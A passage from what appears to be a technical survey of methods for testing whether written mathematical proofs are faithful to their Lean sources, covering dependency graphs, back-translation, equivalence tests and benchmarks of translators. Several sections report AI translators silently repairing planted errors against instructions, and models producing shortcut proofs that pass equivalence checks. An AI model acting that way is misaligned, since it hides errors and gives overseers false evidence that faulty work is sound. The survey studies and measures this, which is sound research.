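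In another project, the mathematician Terence Tao noticed that an AI-generated proof of a lemma didn't use any of the lemmas around it. The lemma's Lean statement turned out to be wrong. Arrows can occasionally reveal a misstated claim, if the mistake lets a proof skip steps that a proof of the correct claim would need.

Comparing dependency arrows usually doesn't reveal changes to the content of a step. The text that replaces p ≤ n with p < n in the primes proof has the same arrows as its source. Herald's combined proof about the exponential function turns an implication into an equivalence, but the arrow still connects the same two claims. Graders therefore have to compare the content of each step as well. ProofScore's faithfulness mark does this, and the rubric that Mao and colleagues used for Euclid scores structure and content separately.

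### More than one correct graph

Two careful people can draw different graphs for the same proof. In the odd-number example, L4 has an arrow from L1 because L1 introduces k. Someone else might leave the arrow out, since k(k + 1) is even for every integer k, whatever n is. ProofScore allows for several correct graphs, but people have to list them in advance, and a node that matches none of them gets 0.

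A fidelity test needs a definition of dependency based on the steps an argument actually uses. *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (Park, 2026) gives one, drawing an arrow only where the chosen argument uses a step. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a step's premises as a minimal set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. L1 alone is enough to verify L3, and so is L2 alone, so this definition can't distinguish the text from the shortcut.

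Park also points out that simple arrows can't distinguish joint premises from alternative proofs. L6 has two incoming arrows because it needs both L3 and L5. If a text derived L3 by factoring L2 and then remarked that it also follows directly from L1, L3 would have two incoming arrows as well, although either premise would be enough. Park proposes recording the inputs of each argument as a group and choosing one group per claim before measuring anything, but has not yet tested this on real proofs.

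Omitting a step can look like changing a dependency. If a text skips L2 and goes straight from n = 2k + 1 to n² = 4k(k + 1) + 1, its arrow from L1 to L3 doesn't appear in a Lean proof that goes through L2. This shouldn't count as a changed dependency, because the text only shortens the argument. Graders can allow for it by removing L2 from the Lean graph and connecting L1 directly to L3. The omission then affects coverage but not the comparison of arrows. When the text includes L2, the Lean graph should stay as it is, because the text should then use L2 as the Lean proof does.

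### Reasons left implicit

Written proofs often don't name the steps they use. In the odd-number proof, "We can factor this" clearly refers to L2. But L6 begins with only "Therefore", and readers have to notice that it combines the previous sentence with an equation from several sentences earlier.

Kurgan and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much papers leave unstated. Their graph of mathematics papers has about 1.6 arrows per theorem or other statement, while their graph of Lean libraries has about 29. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since the papers cover different mathematics and the Lean count includes some of Lean's automatic machinery. The method also misses many dependencies in the papers. When Kurgan and colleagues had a language model check a sample of arrows, it accepted 98.8% of those based on explicit references but only 42.7% of those inferred from shared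 notation.

Studies of dependencies within an argument used models that are now old. In *Mathematical Derivation Graphs*, Prasad (2024) labeled by hand which equations follow from which in 107 scientific papers. Language models and simpler programs both had F1 scores of about 40–50%, where F1 combines the share of proposed dependencies that are correct with the share of true dependencies found. Mukherjee and colleagues reported F1 scores of 78–90% for GPT-4o on solutions to school and competition problems. GPT-4o found about 90% or more of the premises, but 14–31% of those it proposed were wrong. Current models would probably do better, but neither study tested models on proofs written from Lean.

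An error rate of this size would be a problem, because most arrows in a good text should match. If a text had one changed dependency among 20 arrows and the model misread three others, most of the reported differences would be false alarms. A person should therefore check each difference against the text before counting it as an error.

### Tactics that merge steps

Automation can also leave the Lean graph with fewer steps than the text. Another of Cabral and colleagues' examples is the theorem that x ≥ 0 whenever x⁵ + 7x³ + 5x ≥ x⁴ + x² + 8. The written proof supposes that x is negative. Then x⁵, 7x³ and 5x are negative, so the left-hand side is negative. The terms x⁴, x² and 8 are positive, so the right-hand side is positive and the inequality fails. A typical Lean proof passes the six facts about individual terms to `linarith`, which derives the contradiction in one step. The Lean graph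 therefore lacks the text's two nodes for the signs of the sums.

Graders could merge the two sums and the conclusion into one node before comparing the arrows. They would then see that both proofs start from the signs of the terms, but they couldn't tell whether the text combines these signs as `linarith` does. The script doesn't show which facts the tactic uses. It lists 8 > 0 as an input, but `linarith` doesn't need it, because the other five facts and the supposed inequality imply 8 < 0, which the tactic can reject by arithmetic. The arrow from 8 > 0 may therefore be missing from the proof term, although the text mentions that 8 is positive.

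Proof states are even less informative when a tactic finishes a goal. Kambhamettu and colleagues found that tactics such as `omega`, which proves facts about whole numbers, close the goal without adding a proposition to the proof state. In one of their examples, the last step in the graph had no incoming arrows. A grader who took that graph literally would conclude that every reason in the text for that step was invented.

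Sometimes the two proofs have too little in common for graders to compare their arrows. Kambhamettu and colleagues also tried the theorem that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 when n is odd, which is the odd-number example in another form. The written proof factors n² − 1 as (n + 1)(n − 1), while the generated Lean proof substitutes 2k + 1 for n. The intermediate claims don't match, so graders should report that the text gives a different proof instead of counting every arrow as a separate error.

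## Translating the written proof back into Lean

Comparing arrows shows whether two proofs connect their claims in the same way, but not whether the claims themselves match. To check the claims, a grader can translate the written proof back into Lean, one step at a time. This return check has four stages:

1. Split the written proof into local claims that each make one inference.
2. Write each claim in Lean, with the assumptions available at that point.
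3. Try to prove it.
4. Compare it with the claims in the source proof.

Two systems from 2026 carry out the first three stages, but on written proofs that have no formal source. Only the fourth stage concerns fidelity. Blind back-translation and formal equivalence tests could help with it, though researchers have developed both mainly for theorem statements.

### Three questions about one step

A successful proof in the third stage is easy to misread, because it is not always clear which question it answers. A step can be true, it can follow from what the text has established, and it can occur in the source proof. Here are three claims that a written version of the primes proof might contain, where p is again the smallest factor of n! + 1 that is greater than 1:

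| Claim in the text | Is it true? | Does it follow from what the text has established? | Is it in the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supposing that p ≤ n: "p divides 1." | no | yes | yes |
| "If n + 1 is prime, then p = n + 1." | yes | yes, by Wilson's theorem | no |
| "Since p is prime, p is at least n." | yes | not from the reason given | yes, with a different reason |

A proof by contradiction deliberately derives a false claim, here that a prime p divides 1, from the supposition p ≤ n. A grader who left that supposition out of the Lean statement would reject a faithful step.

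The second claim is an addition. Wilson's theorem says that if n + 1 is prime, it divides n! + 1. No smaller number except 1 does, so p must be n + 1. The claim is easy to state in Lean:

```lean
theorem p_eq (n : ℕ) (h : Nat.Prime (n + 1)) :
    minFac (n ! + 1) = n + 1
```

Lean accepts a proof of this added claim, but that only shows the claim is correct. The source proof contains neither the claim nor Wilson's theorem, so the claim is still an unsupported step, even though it might interest readers.

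In the third claim, the text skips the argument by contradiction. If the Lean version assumes only that p is prime, the claim is false, since p could be 2 and n could be 5. If it also assumes the definition of p, a capable prover can find the missing argument and prove the claim. The grader then knows that the claim is true, but not that the text justified it.

Too much context causes another problem in a proof by contradiction. Once the text supposes that p ≤ n, the assumptions contradict each other, so anything follows from them. Lean could prove that p divides 2, or that n = 17. For such steps, graders have to look at how the Lean proof reached its conclusion.

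How a grader splits the text also affects the result. Hu and Grechuk (2025), in *StepProof*, split written proofs into separately checkable subproofs and got better results after small manual changes to the texts. Such changes are reasonable when the goal is a verified proof, but in a fidelity test they would alter the text being measured. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues avoid the problem by having their model write both versions together and instructing it not to cover several English claims with a single opaque automation call. A grader who receives a finished text can't impose that format on it.

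### Local obligations in FaithSieve

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to find the first error in a written proof. The system has no source proof to compare with, so it tests whether steps follow logically, not whether they are faithful to a source.

First, a language model splits the proof into small substeps. Its instructions forbid it to correct mistakes or to drop words such as "only" and "unique". The model then arranges the substeps in a tree of proof states like Lean's, but with assumptions and goals in English. Each substep leads from one state to the next.

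Checking every transition in Lean would take a lot of compute, so a model rates how suspicious each one looks. The system focuses on the earliest suspicious transition and up to six before it. On a set of olympiad problems, it selected 1,720 of 5,458 transitions as candidates.

It turns each selected transition into one or more obligations, which are explicit statements of what has to hold. Their form depends on what the substep does:

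| Substep | Obligation |
|---|---|
| derives a new fact | the fact follows from the earlier assumptions |
| replaces the goal with another | the new goal implies the old one |
| divides the argument into cases | the cases cover every possibility |
| chooses a particular object | the object has the required property |

A substep that both introduces a fact and changes the goal produces two obligations, because the argument for the new goal could otherwise rely on a fact the system hasn't checked.

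Each obligation covers a single step of the text, so that a strong prover can't bypass an error by proving the conclusion another way. If a text argues from A to B and from B to C, a proof that A implies C doesn't establish either step.

One of the paper's examples is about a quadratic ax² + bx + c. The written proof has correctly derived 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14, and it concludes that a = 4/3. Because the step looked wrong, the system tried to prove its negation. This is the Lean statement without the hypotheses that the argument doesn't need:

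```lean
theorem quadratic_coefficient_neg (a b : ℝ)
    (h1 : 12 * a - 2 * b = 20) (h2 : 9 * a + b = 14) :
    ¬ (a = 4 / 3)
```

Lean accepted the proof that a is not 4/3, so the step is definitely wrong. The paper's explanation of this result also contains an error. In it, adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 24, so a = 4/5. The correct sum is 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. The error doesn't affect the Lean theorem, which doesn't give a value for a, and Lean didn't check the explanation.

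When the system finds neither a proof nor a refutation within ten minutes, it records the obligation as inconclusive. It doesn't treat the failure as evidence of an error, since a correct step may be hard to prove automatically.

### Why a high average is not enough

Before trying to prove a Lean statement, FaithSieve estimates whether it expresses the obligation. A model lists the premises and conclusions of the English version and scores how well the Lean version preserves each one, from 0 to 1. It also scores five general aspects, and the system averages them:

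- whether the statement checks the same kind of step
- whether it is about the same objects
- whether implications and quantifiers have the same direction and order
- whether assumptions and conclusions keep their roles
- whether it is a direct mathematical statement and not an empty wrapper

The total combines the three averages:

> faithfulness = √(premises × conclusions) × general aspects

Suppose that the Lean version of the faulty step about the quadratic has a = 4/3 as an extra hypothesis and also as its conclusion. All the original premises are present and the conclusion is unchanged, so both of those averages could be 1. If the checker gives 0 for the roles of assumptions and conclusions and 1 for the other four aspects, the general average is 4/5:

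> √(1 × 1) × 0.8 = 0.8

The statement scores high but is useless as a check, because Lean would prove it by repeating the hypothesis even though the original step is false. A reversed implication would also score 0.8 if the checker deducted points only for direction, even though proving that n² is even whenever n is even doesn't prove the converse.

FaithSieve therefore requires a minimum score for each of direction, logical roles and the conclusion, as well as a minimum total. The model has to revise any statement that misses one of these minimums.

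The scores still come from a language model, and the filter accepts many unfaithful statements. In a sample of 135 statements, human experts judged 20 unfaithful, and the filter had accepted 13 of them. Some were trivial, some had extra assumptions and some had weaker conclusions. About one in nine of the accepted statements was unfaithful.

### What the Lean evidence added

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 350 olympiad problems and 200 university problems. GPT-4o wrote the proofs, and doctoral students in mathematics marked the first error in each or labeled it correct. The table shows how often each system gave exactly the right answer:

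| System | Olympiad | University |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 72.3% | 75.0% |
| FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 | 81.4% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B alone | 53.7% | 61.0% |
| FaithSieve with Qwen3.5-9B | 74.0% | 69.5% |

FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.4 alone. On the olympiad problems, it flagged 14 of the 153 correct proofs, while GPT-5.4 alone flagged 33. Each accepted 8 of the 197 incorrect proofs. On the university problems, FaithSieve accepted 6 incorrect proofs and GPT-5.4 alone accepted 4.

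The researchers also removed or changed parts of FaithSieve. On the olympiad problems with GPT-5.4, its accuracy fell to 60.9% when it worked with whole steps instead of local transitions, and to 70.9% when they disabled or loosened the faithfulness filter. Both figures are below the 72.3% that GPT-5.4 reached alone with a single direct judgment. With this model, FaithSieve therefore did better than the direct judgment only when it checked local transitions and kept the filter at full strength, even though the filter misses many bad translations.

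The comparison with GPT-5.4 alone is somewhat unfair. FaithSieve used about 137 times as many tokens in a test of token use, while the single model had to reply with only "correct" or a step number. When the smaller Qwen model used a similar number of tokens on 241 separate votes, the majority vote was right 51% of the time, compared with 61% for FaithSieve. But that test used arithmetic, object-tracking and bracket-matching problems, so it doesn't settle how much Lean helps with mathematical proofs.

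A fidelity test couldn't use FaithSieve's method of choosing steps. The remark based on Wilson's theorem is correct and probably doesn't look suspicious, so the system would likely skip it. To find additions, graders have to compare every claim with the source, even obviously true ones.

### Students' proofs in LeanSide

*LeanSide* checks students' proofs from a university linear algebra course by translating them into Lean. A model splits each proof into small units and writes one Lean lemma for each assertion. The lemma's hypotheses come from the problem and from anything the student has declared, such as a new variable. Another model then tries to prove the lemma.

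The students don't need to read Lean, because a third component translates each lemma back into English. They can then check whether the translation matches what they meant. The component receives the Lean code and any error message but not the student's text.

In 23 study sessions, students submitted 137 proofs. Experts judged 56 of them correct and complete, and another 24 correct but unfinished. LeanSide flagged 11 of the 56 complete proofs (20%) as containing an error and another 4 (7%) as incomplete.

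The experts also judged individual steps and found 4 too ambiguous to call. For the others, they first asked whether the Lean lemma preserved the student's meaning, and then whether the system reached the right verdict on the faithful lemmas:

| | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,038 | 117 |
| Unfaithful translation | 18 (1.7%) | 22 (18.8%) |
| Faithful translation | 1,020 | 95 |

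LeanSide rejected 40 (3.9%) of the 1,020 correct steps that it had translated faithfully. The proofs average about 8.5 steps, so if these false alarms occurred independently at that rate, about 29% of correct proofs would have at least one. The actual figure was 20%, which suggests that the false alarms were concentrated in certain proofs, or that the correct proofs were shorter than average.

Many of these false alarms came from the design of the prover. To give quick feedback, LeanSide uses fast models with a small library of lemmas written for the expected solutions. A valid step from an unusual solution may need a lemma that isn't in the library. Other steps failed because the student hadn't given the dimensions of a matrix, which most readers would have inferred. Neither kind of failure would be evidence that a model had invented a step.

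Wrong steps were about 11 times as likely as correct ones to be mistranslated. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake that gave two matrices incompatible dimensions, such as leaving out a transpose. The Lean lemma couldn't compile with the mistake in it, so the model fixed the mistake, an example of silent repair, although it had been told to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

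This is a serious weakness for a fidelity test, because graders most want to find the wrong steps. One remedy is to save the first translation of each step and have a person review any changes that the translator makes to get the translation to compile.

The system accepted very few wrong steps. The experts found only one that it accepted without mistranslating it. LeanSide had classified that step as repeating a known fact, so it never used Lean to check it.

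The results come from one course, and the experts followed its marking scheme, so they could count a valid step as wrong if it had less detail than the course expected.

### Blind back-translation

A grader who reads the English before the Lean may read the Lean the way the English led them to expect. Blind back-translation avoids this by having one model describe the Lean in English without seeing the original English. A second model then compares the two English versions.

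Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) use this method in *claimcheck* to check whether a formal statement means the same thing as its English version. They tested it on theorem statements in Lean and two other proof assistants, Isabelle and Rocq, and on Dafny contracts, which specify what a program must do. None of the tests involved written proofs.

In one example, the English describes a program that removes the first element of an array. The Dafny contract requires the result to contain everything from the first position up to, but not including, the last. The blind translator describes this as all the elements except the last one. Comparing that description with the original English makes the mistake obvious, because the contract drops the last element instead of the first.

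The benchmark has 3,234 pairs, including 1,296 in Lean. The researchers took correct pairs from existing collections and introduced errors into some of them, for example by negating a theorem or changing a constant. In 114 of the Lean pairs, they made an inequality stricter or looser, for instance by changing p ≤ n to p < n.

They also rewrote many correct statements without changing their meaning, for example by adding a double negation. Otherwise, a model could have scored well just by noticing which statements looked edited.

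The score is the average of two percentages, the share of faithful pairs that a method accepts and the share of unfaithful pairs that it rejects. These are the results for Lean:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One model compares the English with the Lean | 79.7 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 |
| Blind back-translation, with the judge also shown the Lean | 84.8 |
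| Blind back-translation, with the judge shown only English | 87.9 |

Blind back-translation also had the highest score in the other three languages, but most of the gain came from accepting more of the faithful pairs. For Lean, blind back-translation accepted about 87% of faithful pairs, up from about 70% with the list, but caught 88.4% of unfaithful pairs, down from 95.9%. Someone who mainly wants to catch errors would have done better with the single model and the list.

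The best evidence for hiding the original English from the translator comes from a test in which the translator could see it. The system then caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the unfaithful pairs, depending on the language.

Back-translation has less of an advantage with a stronger judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 94.6 on the Lean pairs in a single call, 95.6 with the list, and 95.2 with the version of back-translation that also shows it the Lean. Amster and colleagues mention an earlier test from the Mathesis project in which back-translation did clearly worse than a direct comparison.

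The two methods can also give similar totals while disagreeing about individual statements. Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, used both to audit theorem statements and definitions from three Lean versions of textbooks. For their own project, the direct comparison found that 42% of the entries differed from the book, and back-translation found 40%. Yet the two methods agreed on whether an entry was acceptable only 72.6% of the time. In one case the direct comparison caught, the book's theorem covered n × n matrices for every n, but the Lean version proved it only for n from 1 to 7.

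Some round trips also translate the English back-translation into Lean again. *ITPEval* (2026) reports that, in its pooled results for Lean, 10.8% of theorem statements passed verification when the model started from the original English and 11.4% when it started from the back-translation. Because both rates are so low, a failure is weak evidence that the back-translation was inaccurate.

To check a written proof by blind back-translation, graders have to start from the source Lean proof. Suppose the source has p ≤ n but a sentence in the text on primes has p < n. If one model formalizes that sentence and another translates the result back into English, the output will again have p < n, and the two English versions will agree. A blind translation of the source would have p ≤ n, so comparing it with the text can reveal the error.

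Even then, both translators may make the same mistake. A second model given the theorem about closed balls without the type of its space might also describe the space as a metric space. Giving the blind translator the full context, including the types of all variables, would reduce this risk.

### Testing whether two Lean statements are equivalent

Another way to compare a step with the source is to state both in Lean and check whether they are equivalent. Graders could then rely on Lean's proofs instead of a model's judgment of two English sentences. The difficulty is choosing a suitable notion of equivalence.

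The strictest useful test is definitional equality, which accepts two statements if Lean can reduce them to the same expression by computing and unfolding definitions. It treats 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 = 2 as the same, but not x + y = z and y + x = z. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) reports that this test recognized only 36% of the correct translations in one set of theorem statements and 6% in another. *ProofBridge* (2025) therefore also runs a limited search for a proof that each theorem implies the other.

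*Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEq+, a widely used test of the second kind. The test assumes one statement and tries to prove the other with a fixed set of tactics, then repeats this in the opposite direction. For example, the primes theorem says that some p satisfies "n ≤ p and p is prime". If another version has "p is prime and n ≤ p", BEq+ only has to swap the two parts.

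On 3,752 human-labeled pairs of theorem statements, 98.0% of the translations that BEq+ accepted were correct, but it accepted only 48.3% of the correct ones. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a particular translation is wrong. Poiroux and colleagues found that BEq+ scores still track human judgments closely when researchers compare whole systems.

An acceptance can also be misleading. In logic, any two provable statements are equivalent, because each can be proved without using the other. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, give the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational", which Mathlib can both prove. BEq+ limits its tactics to avoid such matches, but some get through. On 100 pairs of non-equivalent statements chosen to expose this weakness, it accepted 54:

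| Difference between the two statements | Pairs | Accepted by BEq+ |
|---|---|---|
| One has an extra, easily proved claim | 18 | 18 |
| They are neighbouring theorems about the same objects | 14 | 9 |
| One is an unrelated true fact | 14 | 13 |
| One has contradictory hypotheses | 4 | 4 |
| Errors from an existing benchmark | 50 | 10 |

These pairs don't show how often BEq+ makes such mistakes in ordinary use. But the first row is a reason for caution in fidelity tests, because an unsupported step also adds an extra true claim.

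Li and colleagues propose a stricter test, SemantEq, which lets a proof get from one statement to the other only by rearranging the logic, rewriting with equations and "if and only if" theorems from the library, substituting for variables, or weakening the statement. Their program also inspects the proof term to check that the proof used the statement it started from. The program accepted none of the 100 pairs.

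On the ordinary benchmark, using the published labels, the program recognized 51% of the equivalent pairs, compared with 49% for BEq+. A language model was better at finding proofs, but many of its proofs were shortcuts. With some prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol proved both directions for more than 40% of 104 pairs that the researchers considered non-equivalent. When a program inspected the proofs, it rejected all of these pairs and accepted up to 81% of the equivalent ones.

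Proof steps are harder to compare than theorem statements because they share more context. Every claim that a correct proof derives is provable from the assumptions available at that point. Given the definition of p, Lean can prove that p is prime and also that p = n + 1 whenever n + 1 is prime. An unrestricted test would therefore treat the two claims as equivalent and match the added claim to a step in the source.

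Even the change from p ≤ n to p < n could pass the test. If the context includes the definition of p, which makes p greater than n, both inequalities are false, so each implies the other. Without the definition, the test gives the right answer, because p ≤ n allows p = n and p < n doesn't. SemantEq should reject the misleading proof because it doesn't allow a proof to reach its goal by deriving a contradiction from the context, but Li and colleagues tested it only on complete theorem statements.

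## When Lean accepts a proof that the text does not contain

Translating a written proof back into Lean tests the text only if the translator keeps the text's mistakes, but models often correct them. Suppose a Lean proof contains 2 × 54 = 108, the written version has 118, and the translator restores 108. Lean accepts the restored step, which matches the source, so this silent repair makes a faulty text look faithful.

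Because the source of a written proof is correct, the easiest way to repair a false step in the text is often to restore the source's version. True additions need no repair, so they remain. A return check could therefore flag a harmless remark about Bertrand's postulate but miss a false equation.

### A map that gave two numbers the same pair

Van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026), in *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples*, describe a silent repair in their own work. Given m positive whole numbers and an open interval twice as long as the largest, the problem is to match as many of the numbers as possible with multiples of themselves in the interval, using each multiple only once. The paper proves that the largest number of matches that is always possible is m or ⌈2√m⌉, whichever is smaller.

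GPT-5.4 Pro drafted the proof, and Aristotle, Harmonic's system for formal proofs, wrote it in Lean. The researchers noticed only after the Lean proof was finished that a map in the draft was not injective, meaning it sent two different inputs to the same output. They found this "worrying, but also confusing", because Lean had already accepted the proof.

The map assigns each number a pair of its multiples, one from each half of the interval. If the halves contain L and R multiples and no two numbers share a pair, there are at most L × R numbers. Therefore L + R is at least twice the square root of how many numbers there are, which is the bound the proof needs.

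Choosing the pairs is usually easy. The pair for a number a is its largest multiple in the left half and the next multiple. The two differ by a, so no other number can have the same pair. The choice is harder when the interval starts at a multiple of the largest number. The proof then uses the midpoint only for the largest number, so the others have to avoid it.

Take the numbers 3, 6 and 9 and the interval from 0 to 18, with the midpoint 9 reserved for the number 9. The number 6 gets the pair (6, 12). The number 3 would get (9, 12), but 9 is taken. An obvious replacement is the pair of multiples of 3 on either side of the midpoint, which is (6, 12) again. The paper doesn't print the draft's map, but this is one way for such a map to fail. Aristotle's map avoids the clash by moving two multiples out from the midpoint instead of one:

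| Number | Obvious pair | Aristotle's pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (6, 12) | (3, 15) |
| 6 | (6, 12) | (6, 12) |

Aristotle's general rule uses this wider pair when a divides the midpoint but 2a doesn't, provided 2a is less than the largest number. For the other numbers that divide the midpoint, it uses the multiples on either side. A short divisibility argument then rules out every clash.

To find out what happened, van Doorn and colleagues had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary language. They then used Aristotle's map in the published paper. The repair was useful to them because they wanted a correct theorem, but anyone who used Lean's acceptance to test the draft would have passed it despite its broken step.

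Checking that step separately could have caught the error. The map as the draft defines it is not injective, and two numbers that map to the same value are enough to show this. But the check would have worked only if the translator had copied the faulty definition into Lean, and Aristotle had replaced it.

### Planting false steps

One case can't show how often translators make such repairs. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, measure this by planting errors in correct solutions. They work from English to Lean and translate single steps as theorem statements, without proofs. Their method has four stages:

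1. Take 1,179 solutions to mathematics problems that human experts have marked as free of errors. GPT-5.2 splits them into steps and lists what each step depends on, which yields 12,784 steps to test.
2. Have GPT-5.2 change each step as little as possible so that it becomes false but still looks plausible.
3. Ask the translator under test for a Lean statement of the original step and of the altered one.
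4. Have a prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, try to prove each statement and also its negation.

The verdict depends on which proof Lean accepts:

| | Lean accepts a proof of the statement | Lean accepts a proof of its negation |
|---|---|---|
| Original step | the translation is still true | the translator introduced an error |
| Altered step | the translator turned a false step into a true statement | the translation is still false |

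If the prover finds neither proof, the step gets no verdict. A weak prover can therefore hide repairs but can't invent them.

The advantage of this design is that no model has to judge whether the English and the Lean mean the same thing, but it requires the altered steps to be false. Three language models judged that 97.8% of the alterations had worked, and human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2's verdict on 95.9% of a sample of 219.

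A translation can pass the test without being faithful. Cornish and colleagues point out that a translator could write 0 = 0 for every true step and 0 = 1 for every false one. Such a translator would make no detectable errors while discarding almost everything in the text.

### Five ways to make a false step true

The altered steps became true in several ways, and only some of these are repairs in the ordinary sense:

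| Altered step | What the translator wrote | Why Lean accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | the correct product, 108 (StepFun) | The error is gone. |
| A line segment is 12 units long. (It is 13.) | 12 = 12 (GPT-5.2) | The line segment is gone. |
| 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | the same equation for natural numbers (Qwen Plus) | Lean rounds natural-number division down, so both sides are 0. |
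| If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (It is 45.) | the same claim for a natural number x (Kimina) | No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so anything follows. |
| Change = amount paid + total cost | the equation as both hypothesis and conclusion (Claude Opus 4.7) | The statement assumes what it has to prove. |

StepFun's translation is the most dangerous for a fidelity test because it restores the source's own claim, so a grader comparing the two would find nothing wrong. The other four translations still differ from the original step, so the grader could notice a problem. The benchmark counts all five as silent correction, so its silent-correction rates are higher than the rate of true repairs.

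### Which translators repaired most

The researchers tested four small models trained to translate into Lean (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun) and four general-purpose models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen Plus, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2). All the specialized models often turned false steps into true statements. Goedel did so most often on the three hardest of the four problem collections, although it was the least likely to turn a true step into a false statement.

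Cornish and colleagues see a tension here between translating correct steps well and preserving incorrect ones. A model trained to produce Lean that can be proved learns to write provable statements, even when they differ from the text. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern could be that Herald failed to produce usable Lean more often than Goedel, so it had fewer chances to repair anything. The researchers include these failures when they divide the number of repairs by the number of altered steps.

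The benchmark also combines the failures into one score:

> unfaithfulness = ½ × (true steps made false) + ½ × (false steps made true) + (share with no usable Lean)

Goedel had the best score of the four specialized models despite its repairs, because it rarely failed in the other two ways. The ranking could mislead someone choosing a translator for a fidelity test, because repairs, unlike failures to produce Lean, are not visible.

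When a program introduced cruder errors by changing a number or an operator, the share of altered steps that Goedel translated into provable statements rose by about 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder collections. The researchers think such errors are easier to notice and correct. Some of the rise may come from steps that stayed true by accident, since the program could turn "17 is odd" into "13 is odd".

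All four general-purpose models made fewer repairs than the specialized ones, but they had instructions not to correct mistakes, with examples of false equations copied faithfully into Lean. The comparison can't show how much of their advantage comes from these instructions.

### Rewording a proof and changing one step

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested the translation of whole proofs into Lean. They took 744 school, undergraduate and competition problems, each with a theorem and a written proof. In some versions they reworded the theorem and the whole proof without changing the mathematics, and in others they altered only one detail.

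Rewording should make no difference to a translator that follows the mathematics. A translation counted as correct if it compiled and a model grader found both the statement and the proof consistent with the text. On miniF2F, a set of 244 problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 correctly translated 1.2% of the original texts and 12.7% of the texts in one of four rewordings. ProofBridge's success rate fell from 21.3% on the original texts to 17.6% on two of the rewordings. It was 4.1 percentage points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original texts but behind it on all four rewordings.

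Some of this variation is chance, because each model translated each text only once. In another test with eight translations per text, style still had a small but consistent effect. A return check could therefore give two equally faithful written proofs different scores because one uses numbered steps and the other uses paragraphs.

The local changes test for silent repair directly. In one of the researchers' examples, a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14. If an edit changes 14 to 16, a faithful translation should contain 2x = 16, even though Lean will reject the proof. Other edits reverse a symbol, such as + or ≤, or delete the reason for a step while keeping its conclusion. After a deletion, a faithful translation leaves the conclusion unproved, for example with the command `sorry`.

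A model grader decided whether each translation kept the edit, restored the original or did neither. These are the percentages that kept the edit in proofs from miniF2F, leaving out translations that did neither:

| Model | Number changed | Symbol changed | Reason deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 7.3 | 3.6 | 42.6 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3 | 8.3 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 8.3 | 7.9 | 25.0 |
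| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.1 | 2.6 | 37.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 8.3 | 21.4 |
| ProofBridge | 39.4 | 44.9 | 13.6 |
| ProofFlow | 32.6 | 27.0 | 28.6 |

ProofBridge and ProofFlow, the only two tested systems designed to translate proofs, kept changed numbers and symbols most often, but both still restored the original more than half the time. For example, ProofBridge wrote 4 = 2² when translating an edited proof that rewrote 4 as 5². ProofFlow builds a graph of the text's dependencies, but it still made such repairs.

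The results for deleted reasons are even weaker than they look, because about two-thirds of the deletions that the smallest Kimina model "kept" were translations with an empty proof. These probably reflect the model's limited ability more than its fidelity. If a model fills in a deleted reason during a return check, the text appears to cover more of the source than it does.

Models followed edits to the theorem statement more often. ProofBridge kept about 80% of those edits and Gemini about 23%. Gui and colleagues conclude that the models tend to prove the stated theorem in their own way instead of translating the proof they are given. So a translator that does well on theorem statements may still be unsuitable for checking proofs.

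### How much depends on the instructions

Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two best models in FaithformBench, but in Gui and colleagues' study it undid more than 90% of the changes to numbers and symbols in proofs. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Cornish and colleagues asked for one statement without a proof and told the model to preserve errors, while Gui and colleagues asked for a whole proof that compiles. A proof with a false step can't normally compile, so the model had to either depart from the text or disobey the prompt.

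Gui and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might improve fidelity. Their results are therefore good evidence of what models do when asked for compilable Lean, which is the usual request, but they don't show that the models can't copy a mistake.

A return check could miss many of the false steps in a written proof. Suppose that a proof has 100 steps and 10 are false. When a number or symbol had been changed, ProofBridge restored the original in about 58% of cases, averaged over both problem sets. At that rate, about 6 of the 10 errors would disappear, and the check would count 96 steps as sound instead of 90. The five models that weren't designed for this task restored the original in about 94% of cases, so on average fewer than one of the 10 errors would remain.

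Real mistakes may be easier or harder to repair than these edits, so the figures only illustrate the size of the problem. Graders could estimate how often their own translator repairs errors by planting some in the text before they run the check. If 6 of 10 planted errors disappeared, they would know to distrust a clean result. This procedure is adapted from the two studies and is not established, and it works only if the planted errors resemble those that models make.

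### OpenAI's two Navier–Stokes proofs

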